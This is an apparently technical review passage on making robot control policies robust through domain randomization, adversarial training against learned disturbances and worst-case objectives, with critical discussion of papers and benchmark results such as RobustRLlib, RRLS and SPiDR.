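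These tests show that the policy could cope with some unplanned disturbances, but not how often, because the team did not measure success rates. Some disturbances were also closer to the training than others. Training had included varied friction, which resembles the effect of a glove, and random forces generated by untrained neural networks, which resemble a poke. Tied fingers are harder to match to anything in the training.

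### Memory as a way to adapt

Akkaya and colleagues propose that their policy learned to work out the physics of the cube in front of it, rather than handling all cubes in the same cautious way. The policy was a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at every step. They argue that if training includes too many simulated environments for the network to store a solution for each, the network has to learn a procedure for adapting.

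In the earlier block experiments, policies with memory reached a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, compared with 3 or 3.5 for policies without it. In a simulator without randomization, both kinds learned equally fast and performed equally well, so memory was useful because the physics varied.

The team tested the Rubik's Cube policy in simulated trials of 50 flips each. The average flip time fell to about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than for the first flip, and failures were most common at the start. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, the next flip took longer, then times fell again. The delay was smaller than at the start of a trial because the cube was already well placed in the hand. Part of the early slowness therefore came from awkward starting positions rather than an empty memory.

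Changing the physics without erasing the memory caused more failures than erasing it, apparently because outdated information was worse than none. When the researchers disabled a joint partway through a trial, failures jumped and then gradually declined. But performance never quite reached that of trials in which the joint was disabled from the start, and those never matched trials with an intact hand.

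The team also trained a small separate network to predict the cube's size and mass from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance, but later more than 80 percent were correct. For mass, accuracy reached only 50 to 60 percent, perhaps because mass matters little when the hand turns the cube slowly. This is good evidence that the memory holds information about the physics. Together with the erasure tests, it makes adaptation a plausible explanation for the transfer, though the detailed measurements all come from simulation.

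### When averaging limits the worst loss

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why memory matters. It defines the sim-to-real gap as the policy's regret on the real system. It considers M equally likely simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, though nobody knows which.

Suppose a policy explores, works out which simulator it is in, and then acts well there, with regret of at most C on every simulator. Domain randomization finds the policy with the highest average return and therefore the lowest average regret, so that policy's average regret is also at most C. Its total regret over all M simulators is then at most M·C. Because regret is never negative, its regret on any single simulator, including the one that matches reality, is also at most M·C.

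In an episode of H steps, C grows roughly in proportion to √H, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer. A policy without memory cannot identify the simulator, and in the worst case its loss per step does not shrink. The argument derives a limit on the worst case from an objective based only on the average, and the limit includes a factor of M as a result.

If parameters vary continuously, 1/p replaces M in the bound, where p is the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system, and the bound gains a small term for the remaining difference. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that under uniform sampling p shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters. If each of the 95 parameters in the puck experiment had a one-in-ten chance of being close enough, p would be 10⁻⁹⁵ and the bound would be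 useless. The same paper argues that worst-case training avoids this problem because it needs no distribution, although it still requires choosing the set of simulators and solving a harder optimization problem.

The puck policy worked anyway, probably in part because many of the parameters hardly affect the task. The theorem does not establish that, and its other conditions are also strong. Besides an exact match among the simulators, it requires that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. A hand that cannot pick up its cube after dropping it fails this condition. Chen and colleagues prove that without the condition, regret can grow in proportion to episode length.

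### Choosing ranges and choosing levels

Ranges that are too narrow can miss the real robot, as the manual ranges did after the hand changed. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) shows the opposite problem in simulation, where very wide ranges led to weak policies or slow learning. Its algorithm starts with wide ranges and shifts probability toward levels where the policy earns high returns, with a penalty for moving too far from the original distribution. For a simulated hopper, it narrowed the range of body densities from 10–5,000 to 400–4,000, in the simulator's units. However, it may also drop levels that are difficult but solvable, and the real robot may match one of them.

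*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) looks for difficult levels instead. The method needs a reference level with default settings. A set of samplers proposes other levels, and the current policy runs on both. A classifier then learns to tell from the policy's movements whether it was on the reference level or a proposed one. Samplers earn more reward when the classifier can distinguish their levels from the reference, and a further term pushes them to propose different levels from one another. The policy trains on the proposed levels. As it learns to handle them, its behavior there becomes more like its behavior on the reference level, and the samplers move on to other levels.

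In a simulated moon landing with engine strengths from 8 to 20, uniform sampling produced a policy that failed with weak engines. Active sampling shifted toward weak engines late in training, and the resulting policy did nearly as well as one trained on a range the researchers had picked by hand. On two tasks with real robot arms, active sampling performed as well as uniform sampling or better, and its results varied less. Uniform sampling sometimes made policies lose skills they had learned, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to constantly mixing easy and hard levels.

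This method is close to worst-case training and can fail in the same way. When the engine range started at 6, the samplers concentrated on engines so weak that a safe landing was almost impossible, and the policies became useless. The researchers had to raise the lower limit themselves. Unusual movement is also an imperfect sign of difficulty, since a policy may need to move differently on a level it already handles well.

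### Walking robots

Randomization is now a standard part of training for walking robots. In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) write that reinforcement learning entirely in simulation is a widely used way to build walking controllers. They list randomization, careful measurement of the motors and online adaptation among the key techniques for moving these controllers to hardware. Robots trained this way have coped well with terrain that disrupts controllers based on simplified models.

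The review also says that randomization makes policies resilient "at the cost of optimality," because it produces an average solution rather than one fitted to a particular robot and its surroundings. Controllers designed for a range of systems also lost some performance in the linear example with one unknown number. Newer walking controllers reduce this loss by explicitly and continuously estimating the physical parameters as the robot moves, which the robot hand's memory seems to have learned to do by itself. Frey and colleagues add that certifying the safety of walking policies remains an open problem, and that robots can already do much more than anyone can formally guarantee.

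## Robots trained against an adversary

Domain randomization requires a list of what might vary. The OpenAI team could randomize friction and motor delays because they had thought of them, but the screw hole that sometimes caught their block was not on the list. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argued that nobody can list every way in which a simulator differs from the world. But many of these differences act like an extra force on the robot. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact points against the direction of motion. They therefore expected that a policy that could withstand the worst forces of a given size would also withstand many errors in the simulator. The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs controllers for the worst disturbance of limited size.

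### A second network that applies forces

The method trains two neural networks in one simulator, the robot's policy and an adversary. The adversary applies forces of limited strength to points on the robot's body that the researchers picked in advance, such as the foot of a simulated one-legged hopper or both feet of a two-legged walker. At every time step, both networks observe the robot's state and act. The adversary's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed.

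Training alternates between the two:

1. The algorithm keeps the adversary fixed and updates the policy several times, so that it collects more return despite the forces.
2. It then keeps the policy fixed and updates the adversary, so that the forces reduce the return.
3. It repeats both steps, 500 times on most tasks.

If the adversary never changed, the policy could just learn to cancel one pattern of forces. In theory, the process should end at an equilibrium where neither network can improve against the other. Finding that equilibrium exactly takes too much computation for robots like these, and training the two networks in turn approximates it with less.

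The force limit plays a role similar to ε in conditional value at risk. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and a higher limit concentrates training on worse outcomes. Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong forces make learning unstable, and that an adversary with no reasonable limit can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

Some of the attacks were clever. In one task, a robotic cart had to balance a pole. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under it. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

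The team trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. In the undisturbed simulator, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, versus 5,093 for the best ordinary policy. On the walker, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418, and on the other three tasks they were almost equal. Adversarial training therefore did not noticeably reduce performance in normal conditions.

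The researchers then changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground, which had stayed constant in training. For most combinations of mass and friction, the adversarially trained policies kept clearly more of their return than the ordinary policies did. This supports the idea that training against an adversary's forces can also prepare a policy for other kinds of change. But the ordinary policies had trained in an unvarying simulator, so the study does not compare adversarial training with domain randomization. All its tests were also run in simulation.

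### One adversary or several

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) doubt that one adversary is enough. They imagine a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind at a certain spot always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there and may topple when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the adversary's choices helps little, because the gusts cancel out on average. The robot needs to prepare for a strong, steady wind from an unknown side. A single adversary of the usual kind cannot create this uncertainty, but a group can if the algorithm picks one member at random for each episode.

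Their adversaries add disturbances of up to a quarter of the robot's own range to its motor commands, instead of pushing its body. Each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it took part. Any differences between the members of a group come only from their random starting points and the randomness of training.

To check for overfitting, the team tested each policy against adversaries from other training runs, which obeyed the same limits. Policies trained against one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against the others. Policies trained against three adversaries still did well. A high return at the end of training against a single adversary is therefore poor evidence that the return will stay high against everything an adversary is allowed to do.

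The team also tested the policies under changed mass and friction, which none of the adversaries could alter directly. The first set of tests used the same ranges the domain randomization policy had trained on, which gave that policy an advantage. The second set gave some body parts the highest friction in the range and others the lowest. The table lists average returns over ten training runs.

| Robot and test | No disturbance | Randomization | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
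|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, training range | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, mixed friction | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah, training range | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed friction | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs), training range | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant (four legs), mixed friction | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

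Training against a group of adversaries helped a lot on the hopper, somewhat on the half-cheetah and hardly at all on the ant. On the first set of tests, training against a single adversary worked about as well as training without one. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto's team had better results with one adversary because Pinto's team chose the points of attack by hand. Domain randomization was best on the hopper and the ant, even with mixed friction.

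On the half-cheetah, the policy trained with randomization did much worse than one trained with no disturbance, even across the range of conditions it had trained on, in which friction varied from 0.1 to 0.9 times its normal value. The randomized policy became good at running on very slippery ground and did badly elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this partly to the averaging objective and partly to difficulty with optimization.

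The table suggests that optimization was the larger problem. The policy trained without disturbances had seen only normal friction, yet its average over the randomized range was much higher than that of the policy trained with randomization. If randomized training had succeeded in maximizing that average, its policy would have been at least as good. When the team changed the friction range to 0.5–1.5, randomization became the most robust method. Automatic domain randomization, which widens a range only as the policy's performance improves, is one way to avoid picking such ranges by hand.

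On the hopper's mixed-friction tests, returns rose with the number of adversaries up to three and then tended to fall, possibly because each adversary received less training. The team had no firm theory of why groups of adversaries help. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) argues that averaging over every member of the group can reduce robustness. Its researchers trained new adversaries against each finished policy, and the policies trained with their method withstood them better than those trained with the method of Vinitsky and colleagues.

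### Impossible disturbances

Adversaries can still make the task impossible when several are used. Lanier and colleagues can prevent this by penalizing levels, such as the locked cabinet, where the best attainable return is below a threshold. Their algorithm estimates that return by training a separate policy on that level alone.

In the lava gridworld, with a threshold of −10, this method ruled out goals in the lava and produced an agent that searched the platform. The team then tested it on a simulated half-cheetah, hopper and walker. The adversary set the distribution of random horizontal pushes to the torso, and some settings made progress nearly impossible. To identify these, the researchers trained seven policies on each of 121 settings. They scored every method by its lowest return over the settings that met the threshold.

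Plain maximin training failed consistently, because the adversary kept choosing impossible pushes, from which the robot learned nothing useful. Domain randomization and minimax regret, another method for handling impossible levels, did well at some thresholds and poorly at others. The feasibility method did well at every threshold, which was partly to be expected because it was trained to optimize the same score, with the same threshold, that was used to evaluate it. Plain maximin's failure is more informative, since it happened with only two adjustable numbers.

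The method also takes a lot of computation. Each round adds a few levels at random, with no real search by the adversary, and the algorithm then works out how often to train on each. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that a large level space would need a more efficient search.

In the kind of training Pinto and colleagues introduced, the adversary can learn faster than the robot, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and the training unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses this with an objective that divides the robot's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the disturbances. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. This discourages large disturbances without a separate penalty to tune.

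### Learned attacks on walking robots

An adversary can also test a policy after training. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, did this with controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They rewarded the adversary for making the robot fall, tilt, shake or overload its motors. When they instead used the usual reward, which is the negative of the robot's return, the adversary made the robot walk badly but not fall. They also forced the attacks to change smoothly, because real sensor errors do not jump back and forth between extremes.

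The first controller tested was a simple one that could not see the terrain and had trained without random pushes. It had to walk forward on flat ground in simulation while forces of up to 100 newtons in each direction acted on its body. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time. The adversary could adjust its force at every control step in response to the robot's movements, while the random pushes changed at most once every two seconds. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of choosing the worst force from the effect of changing the force more often.

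People also had trouble finding the weakness. The team gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, which controlled the pushes and part of the robot's steering. Three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary slowed to five changes per second took 1.4 seconds.

Shi and colleagues trained another controller with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times per second. It withstood larger forces than a controller trained without them, but a learned adversary could still make it fall using forces within the same limit. The researchers suggest that random draws rarely produce a harmful sequence because there are so many possible sequences.

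The main target was a far more capable controller, which a team had used to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. It had been trained with varied terrain, noise and pushes, and it rarely failed in the real world. The adversary could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 meters per second, shift the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. In simulation, any two of these attacks together made the robot fall, though none did alone.

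The team could not reproduce the forces accurately on the real robot, so they repeated the attack with only false commands and orientation errors. On flat ground the robot lost its balance, and the operators stopped the test just before it fell. With errors of at most 2 degrees it stayed up, both in simulation and in reality. The researchers measured the robot's actual orientation errors on a flat indoor floor and found peaks of almost 3 degrees, so the errors in the attack were realistic in size. The study did not measure how often natural errors would occur in such a damaging order together with damaging commands.

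Shi and colleagues then continued training this controller, replacing the random disturbances with the learned adversary 5 percent of the time. A newly trained adversary could not topple the robot under the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees and an operator pushing the real robot. The robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost it under the original controller. On four types of simulated terrain, retraining changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 meters per second.

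A controller that withstands a second attack may still have weaknesses, because each training run of the adversary tends to settle on one strategy and the method does not guarantee finding them all. The team demonstrated this with a controller whose random pushes in training came only from roughly the front and back. The first adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the controller resisted those pushes, but a second adversary showed that it was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. Two rounds of attack and retraining made up for the lack of sideways pushes in the randomization because the adversary was allowed to push sideways from the start.

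### Random and learned disturbances within the same limits

In many comparisons of random and adversarial training, the two methods also differ in what they can disturb. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going*, removed this difference in experiments with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Random draws and a learned adversary could alter the same quantities, including sensor readings, the terrain map, motor commands and joint torques, up to the same limits. Like Shi and colleagues, they rewarded the adversary for causing falls and instability. Training alternated between the adversary and the robot's policy, which could already walk or imitate recorded human movements at the start.

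The table lists how often the simulated robot completed its task, in percent.

| Policy trained with | Tested with random disturbances | Tested with learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3 | 0 |
| Random disturbances | 94.4 | 0 |
| Learned attacks | 97.4 | 95.7 |

Each policy has an advantage on the kind of disturbance it trained with. The difference in the first column of results is small compared with the variation in the measurements, so adversarial training at least matched randomization even under random disturbances. The randomized policy, however, failed every time under adversarial disturbances of the same kind and size. Its 94 percent success rate under random disturbances gave no indication of this failure.

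The robot will probably never meet such an adversary, so its performance on ordinary ground matters more. The first version of the study, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), reports 20 trials for each policy on each of five real terrains. The randomized policy succeeded in 64 of 100 trials and the adversarially trained one in 90. Adversarial training raised the success rate from 55 to 90 percent on slopes, from 45 to 85 on stairs, from 70 to 90 on both gravel and sand, and from 80 to 95 on grass. The randomized policy often tripped on thin ridges where two terrains met, which the robot's laser-based map often missed.

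In another test the robot had to imitate 48 seconds of dancing. The randomized policy accumulated errors and lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained policy finished.

Nobody chose these terrains by searching for the policies' weaknesses, so the results are better evidence of reliability in new situations than results from simulated attacks. But the results come from one robot and one laboratory. Adversarial training also started from an existing policy, so extra training could explain part of the improvement unless the randomized policy was trained for just as long.

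The disturbance can also come from the robot's own body. In *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning* (2025), the policies for the upper and lower body train against each other, so that the legs learn to keep the robot stable and follow speed commands while the arms and torso move.

### Giving difficult simulators more weight

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, combine an adversary with a set of randomized simulators. Their method sits between uniform randomization and maximin. It starts with ordinary weights ρ(k) for the simulators, estimates the value h(k) that the current policy achieves in each, and sets new weights

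w(k) proportional to ρ(k) · exp(−β · h(k)).

At β = 0 the weights don't change, and as β grows they concentrate on the simulators where the policy does worst. The algorithm picks β so that the new weights are a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old ones. For example, if three simulators start with equal weights and the policy's values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, then β = 2 gives weights of about 18, 22 and 60 percent, and β = 10 gives the worst simulator 99 percent.

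A similar calculation applies within each episode. For every action, the algorithm samples several possible next states and takes an exponential average of their values that gives more weight to low ones, like the entropic risk from the linear controller problem. A small neural network estimates how strong this weighting should be, again within a fixed divergence limit. Because no network has to generate forces, this method avoids some of the instability of training two opponents.

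The most informative test used a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to 0.5 meters long. For the test, the researchers doubled both maximums and the range of random disturbances, which put the test outside the range of conditions used in training.

| Method | Error in training conditions (cm) | Error outside them (cm) | Crashes outside them |
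|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| Worst few percent (*EPOpt*) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| One adversary (Pinto's method) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

Training against a single adversary led to about twice as many crashes as domain randomization, which fits the earlier finding that one adversary is unreliable. The new method performed best and lost almost no performance in training conditions. Its crash rate of zero is uncertain because the paper bases the rates on 20 episodes, and a drone that crashed in one flight out of ten would still have about a 12 percent chance of completing 20 without a crash. The table also lists rates of 12 and 16 percent, which 20 episodes cannot produce, so it may combine several sets of flights. The reported errors exclude the flights that crashed, which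 makes the methods that crash often look better.

The authors also trained a simulated two-legged walker while varying its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength between 0.8 and 1.2 times normal, then tested it between 0.5 and 1.5. Performance outside the training range again declined least with their method. The method needs more computation per step than ordinary training, and they did not test it on hardware.

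### The charge of excessive caution

Many researchers worry that a robot trained for the worst case will be too cautious the rest of the time. In the drone experiment, training on the worst few percent of runs increased the error in ordinary conditions from 7.5 to 9.1 centimeters. Shi and colleagues limited their attacks to a small share of training because a large share can make the robot too cautious.

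Zhang and colleagues tested this by training policies against an adversary that attacked at every time step, with attack limits one, two, three and four times the original. As the limits grew, these policies lost more and more performance in an undisturbed simulator, and they lost more than the randomized policies did. The researchers think this happens because a policy can easily detect a constant attack, so it learns to move defensively all the time instead of correcting the particular weaknesses that lead to falls.

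Their remedy is to attack only when the robot is vulnerable. At each step t the adversary makes an extra choice b(t), which is 1 if it attacks and 0 if it does not. It then maximizes

total attack reward − λ · Σ b(t),

where λ is the price of each attack. If λ is 0.1, an attack is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.1 to the expected attack reward. In one example, the adversary left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked a few times as it was about to climb stairs, which was enough to make it fall. The share of steps under attack was higher on difficult terrain than on flat ground, and higher for dancing than for walking.

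Policies trained this way lost performance more slowly as the limits grew. At the normal limits, the selectively trained policy followed speed commands better than the randomized one, even without disturbances. In the final version of the study, its average error was 0.19 meters per second, compared with 0.25 for the randomized policy. The first version reported a much smaller difference, 0.195 compared with 0.206.

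These results, along with the small effect of retraining the four-legged robot, show that worst-case training does not have to make robots slow or clumsy. But designers have to choose the adversary's penalty for attacking, λ, well. In the movement-imitation task, performance improved as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, because the attacks became better targeted. It fell again as λ rose to 10, because too few attacks remained for the policy to learn from.

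Selective attacks also leave part of the objection unanswered. Penalizing the adversary for attacking limits how often it attacks, but doesn't make the attacks more likely in reality. At the foot of the stairs, the policy still trains against some of the most harmful errors the limits allow, even if a real sensor would almost never produce them. Designers can set the limits from measurements, as Shi and colleagues did for orientation errors. But to judge whether a slower step is worth the protection, they also need to estimate how likely the errors are, which the worst-case objective doesn't take into account.

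## Robust training methods compared under 273 perturbations

Most of the results so far come from teams that tested their own methods on robots and disturbances they had picked. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 robust training methods and 6 standard ones on shared sets of tests. (Despite the surnames, this is not the team that proved the bound on the sim-to-real gap.) Some methods learn online, by trial and error in a simulator, and others offline, from a fixed record of about a million steps.

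The tests use 273 perturbations, each a specified change to the simulated task. The main set of 220 covers walking robots, robot arms, mazes and vehicles. Another 44 isolate one source of change at a time: the physics, the policy's observations, its actions, or the delays in sensing and acting. The remaining nine come from tests that combine changes. A few further tests change the task's semantics, such as the goal's position.

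In the main tests, the team trained each algorithm five times from different random starting points, then froze the policies so that they could not learn from the tests. Each policy ran for 20 episodes under every perturbation. The team rescaled the returns to make them comparable across tasks. On the hopper, a random policy's return of −20 counts as 0 and an expert's return of 3,234 counts as 100, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. The overall score is an average over perturbations and tasks.

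### Gains over standard training

The 220 perturbations fall into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, gravity is 10 percent above or below normal at the mildest level and 40 percent at the most severe. Both the robust and the standard methods did worse as severity increased. As a group, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level, but only 5.1 points higher at the most severe.

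These leads overstate the effect of robust training itself, because a robust method is usually added to a standard algorithm, and some standard algorithms are better than others. Online methods that disturb the robot's physical surroundings, which are domain randomization and the force adversary of Pinto and colleagues, scored 9.6 points above the average of all the standard algorithms, but 6.6 points (95 percent interval 3.8 to 9.6) above the algorithms they build on. Online methods that change how the policy learns, mostly by falsifying its observations, gained 5.5 points over the algorithms they build on, and the intervals of the two families overlap heavily. Offline methods gained less, between −0.1 and 3.8 points, possibly because the fixed records they learn from contain few examples of the disturbances in the tests.

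The 6.6 points are an average over two methods. These are apparently randomization and one version of Pinto's method, since the comparison has no standard algorithm to match a second version. The appendix shows separate scores for Pinto's method only in charts, and its one table of gains combines the method's results with those for randomization. The gain could therefore be large for one method and very small for the other.

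*RRLS* reports separate figures for the two methods. It builds every method on the same standard algorithm, trains each for five million steps, and repeats the training ten times on each of five simulated robots. It then varies three physical parameters per robot, such as friction and the masses of two body parts. Each column of the table is scaled so that ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3, a method whose adversary chooses the physical parameters directly, scores 1.

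| Method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Adversary applying forces (Pinto's method) | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Adversary altering the policy's actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Adversary choosing the parameters (M2TD3) | 1 | 1 |

Domain randomization had the highest average score and M2TD3 had the highest worst-case score, as their objectives would suggest. Compared with ordinary training, Pinto's method raised the worst-case score but lowered the average. Its worst-case score was higher than randomization's on two robots and lower on three. Results varied so much between training runs that the overall gap between 0.33 and 0.52 is only weak evidence of a difference between the two methods.

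The main score in RobustRLlib is an average, so it favors domain randomization and doesn't measure whether a method improves the worst case.

### Rankings by source of change

Chen and colleagues tested the 44 single-source perturbations only on the hopper. The table lists the online method that did best against each source. One of the two leading methods is ATLA-SA, a version of *alternating training with learned adversaries*, in which an adversary falsifies the policy's observations within set limits.

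| Source of change | Examples | Best online method | Did it train on this source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Motors 20% weaker, pushes of 60 newtons | Domain randomization | Yes |
| Observations | Sensor noise, calculated false readings | ATLA-SA | Yes |
| Actions | Noisy, offset or opposed commands | ATLA-SA | No |
| Latency | Delays of 2 to 16 milliseconds | Domain randomization | No |

Each leader also did best against a source of change that its training had left out. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's declared target does not fully predict where it will do well. There are plausible explanations after the fact, such as that a false observation leads to a wrong action, so training against one may help with the other. But nobody could have relied on the results in the table's last two rows without running the tests.

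Something similar happened with language models that call software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a small model on randomly perturbed tasks that included no runtime errors, yet the model's losses from runtime errors shrank by 8.4 percentage points, about 27 percent. The model had become more persistent in retrying. Failures from omitting a necessary call fell from about 380 to 240, while failures from making a wrong call rose from about 428 to 462. The training did not help the model distinguish between tools with the same name.

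### Base algorithms, budgets and training ranges

The two leaders on the hopper differ in much more than the choice between random and adversarial disturbances. The randomized policy used SAC, a standard algorithm that keeps learning from old attempts, and trained for one million steps. ATLA-SA builds on PPO, which learns only from recent attempts, and trained for about five million. Ordinary PPO got two million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the inventors of ATLA had used the same budgets, but the comparison then cannot separate the effect of the adversary from that of the extra practice. (Steps are also a poor measure of computing cost. On the two-legged walker, two million steps of PPO took half as long as one million of SAC.)

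ATLA-SA has two advantages over ordinary PPO besides its adversary. Its policy has a memory of the last 100 steps and is penalized during training for reacting strongly to small changes in its observations. Memory alone made a large difference for OpenAI's robot hand, so the adversary may account for only part of ATLA-SA's lead.

The ranking also depends on the task. Methods that reuse data from earlier attempts, like SAC, generally scored higher on the walking robots, while PPO and related methods did better in a maze and a car-racing game. Because the hopper is a walking robot, randomization built on SAC probably has an advantage in its tests over adversarial methods built on PPO.

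For the three walking robots, randomization varied gravity, body shape and motor strength during training by only 10 percent in either direction. The mildest tests were at the edge of that range and the rest were outside it. This makes randomization's good result more impressive as extrapolation, although the tests in the main set changed the same three quantities. Pinto's adversary could push the hopper's foot with at most 5 newtons, a twelfth of the force in the push test. Changing either limit might have changed the methods' ranking.

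An earlier benchmark with two of the same authors, *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), provides a partial check. It has more than 60 tasks and lets users disturb observations, actions, rewards or the environment, either at random or with an adversary. The paper's experiments cover far less than the software allows. They test one robust method on an ant and a hopper with changing physics or body shape, and three others, including ATLA, on opening a door and lifting an object. They don't include domain randomization or Pinto's method.

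On the door and lifting tasks, a method called RSC was more robust than ATLA. RSC rewrites past experience to break accidental correlations, and these tests suited that design because they changed pairs of features together, such as the door's distance and the height of its handle. The disturbances were also present during training, whereas most of the tests in RobustRLlib introduce them only after the policy is frozen. This difference matters because Gu and colleagues found that noise reduced the performance of ordinary PPO most when it appeared only after training.

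They also used a language model as an adversary. It received a description of the task and the robot's current state and reward, and it produced a false state for the policy to act on. These false states reduced the return more than random noise from the same range. As with the humanoid of Zhang and colleagues, testing with random noise alone would have made the policy look safer than it was.

### Several changes at once

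Real robots rarely face one change at a time. Chen and colleagues therefore tested their strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and their strongest offline one under combined changes. On the hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength together, and added occasional pushes, noisy commands and a delay of one or two steps. On a simulated arm that pushes an object, they combined physical changes with sensor noise, irregular timing and a displaced goal.

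Under the combined perturbations, both methods fell below half their normal score on both tasks, a larger drop than any single source caused. Physical changes were the most harmful single source. The next most harmful was delay for the hopper, which cut the score by about two thirds, and the moved goal for the arm, which cut it by about a quarter. The hopper falls over if it acts too late, while the arm can recover from many small errors.

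The settings for the arm were extreme. Each segment could weigh 0.03 to 32 times its normal weight, a far wider range than in the puck experiment by Peng and colleagues that inspired the test. Some of these arms may be impossible to control well, so part of the loss may not be due to the training method. The hopper's settings were much milder, which makes its result more worrying. Neither test evaluated domain randomization, although it had done best against physical changes and delays, two of the main components of the tests.

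### Opening a drawer within the joint limits

None of these scores measures whether a robot moves safely. A separate comparison used five methods based on PPO to train a simulated arm to open a drawer. Performance was the share of episodes in which the drawer opened by more than 30 centimeters. The comparison also tracked a cost for breaching the arm's joint limits and the number of episodes in which that cost stayed within a budget of 20. In each of the 14 test conditions, one quantity was outside its randomized training range.

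Randomized PPO opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes but kept the joint-limit cost within budget in 0 percent. A method with a safety constraint also opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes and stayed within budget in 84 percent.

As in the lava gridworld, the problem was that the reward left out a cost, here the one for joint limits. The constrained method also trains on randomized simulators. The experiment therefore supports adding a constraint but does not show that worst-case training is safer than averaging.

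*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the constrained method, warns that limiting the average cost may still not keep a real robot within budget. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in half the simulators and 28 in the other half. Its average of 19 is within a budget of 20, but a real robot that resembles the second half will exceed that budget. The simulators may also all be inaccurate. In the paper's tests on real robots, policies trained with ordinary randomization violated constraints they had been trained to satisfy.

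SPiDR adds a penalty wherever the simulators disagree. At each step, several randomly drawn simulators predict the next state from the same state s and action a, and the method replaces the cost c(s, a) with

c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a),

where v(s, a) is the variance of the predictions, summed over all parts of the state, and λ sets the degree of caution. The policy still maximizes its average return, but it has to keep the average of this higher cost within the budget. As and colleagues prove that the real robot's expected cost then stays within the budget, provided that some policy can satisfy the constraint and the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the worst mismatch between the simulators and reality.

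Nobody can measure that mismatch in advance, so disagreement among the simulators serves as a proxy. If all of them lack a screw hole or a loose mat, they will agree and the penalty will stay small. The guarantee limits only the expected cost, so single episodes can exceed the budget even when it holds. The drawer result rests on three training runs per method, and Laixi Shi co-wrote both SPiDR and RobustRLlib, so an independent replication would be valuable.

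High scores were misleading on a simulated humanoid too. The two policies with the highest scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions.

### Blurred images and changed gravity

The last tests involve a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues trained one on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest perturbation settings, the model kept 95 percent of its normal score under changed gravity but only 33 percent under blurred images. The size of the image change did not explain the loss, since blur altered the images by 13 percent, while a brightness change altered them about seven times as much and barely lowered the score.

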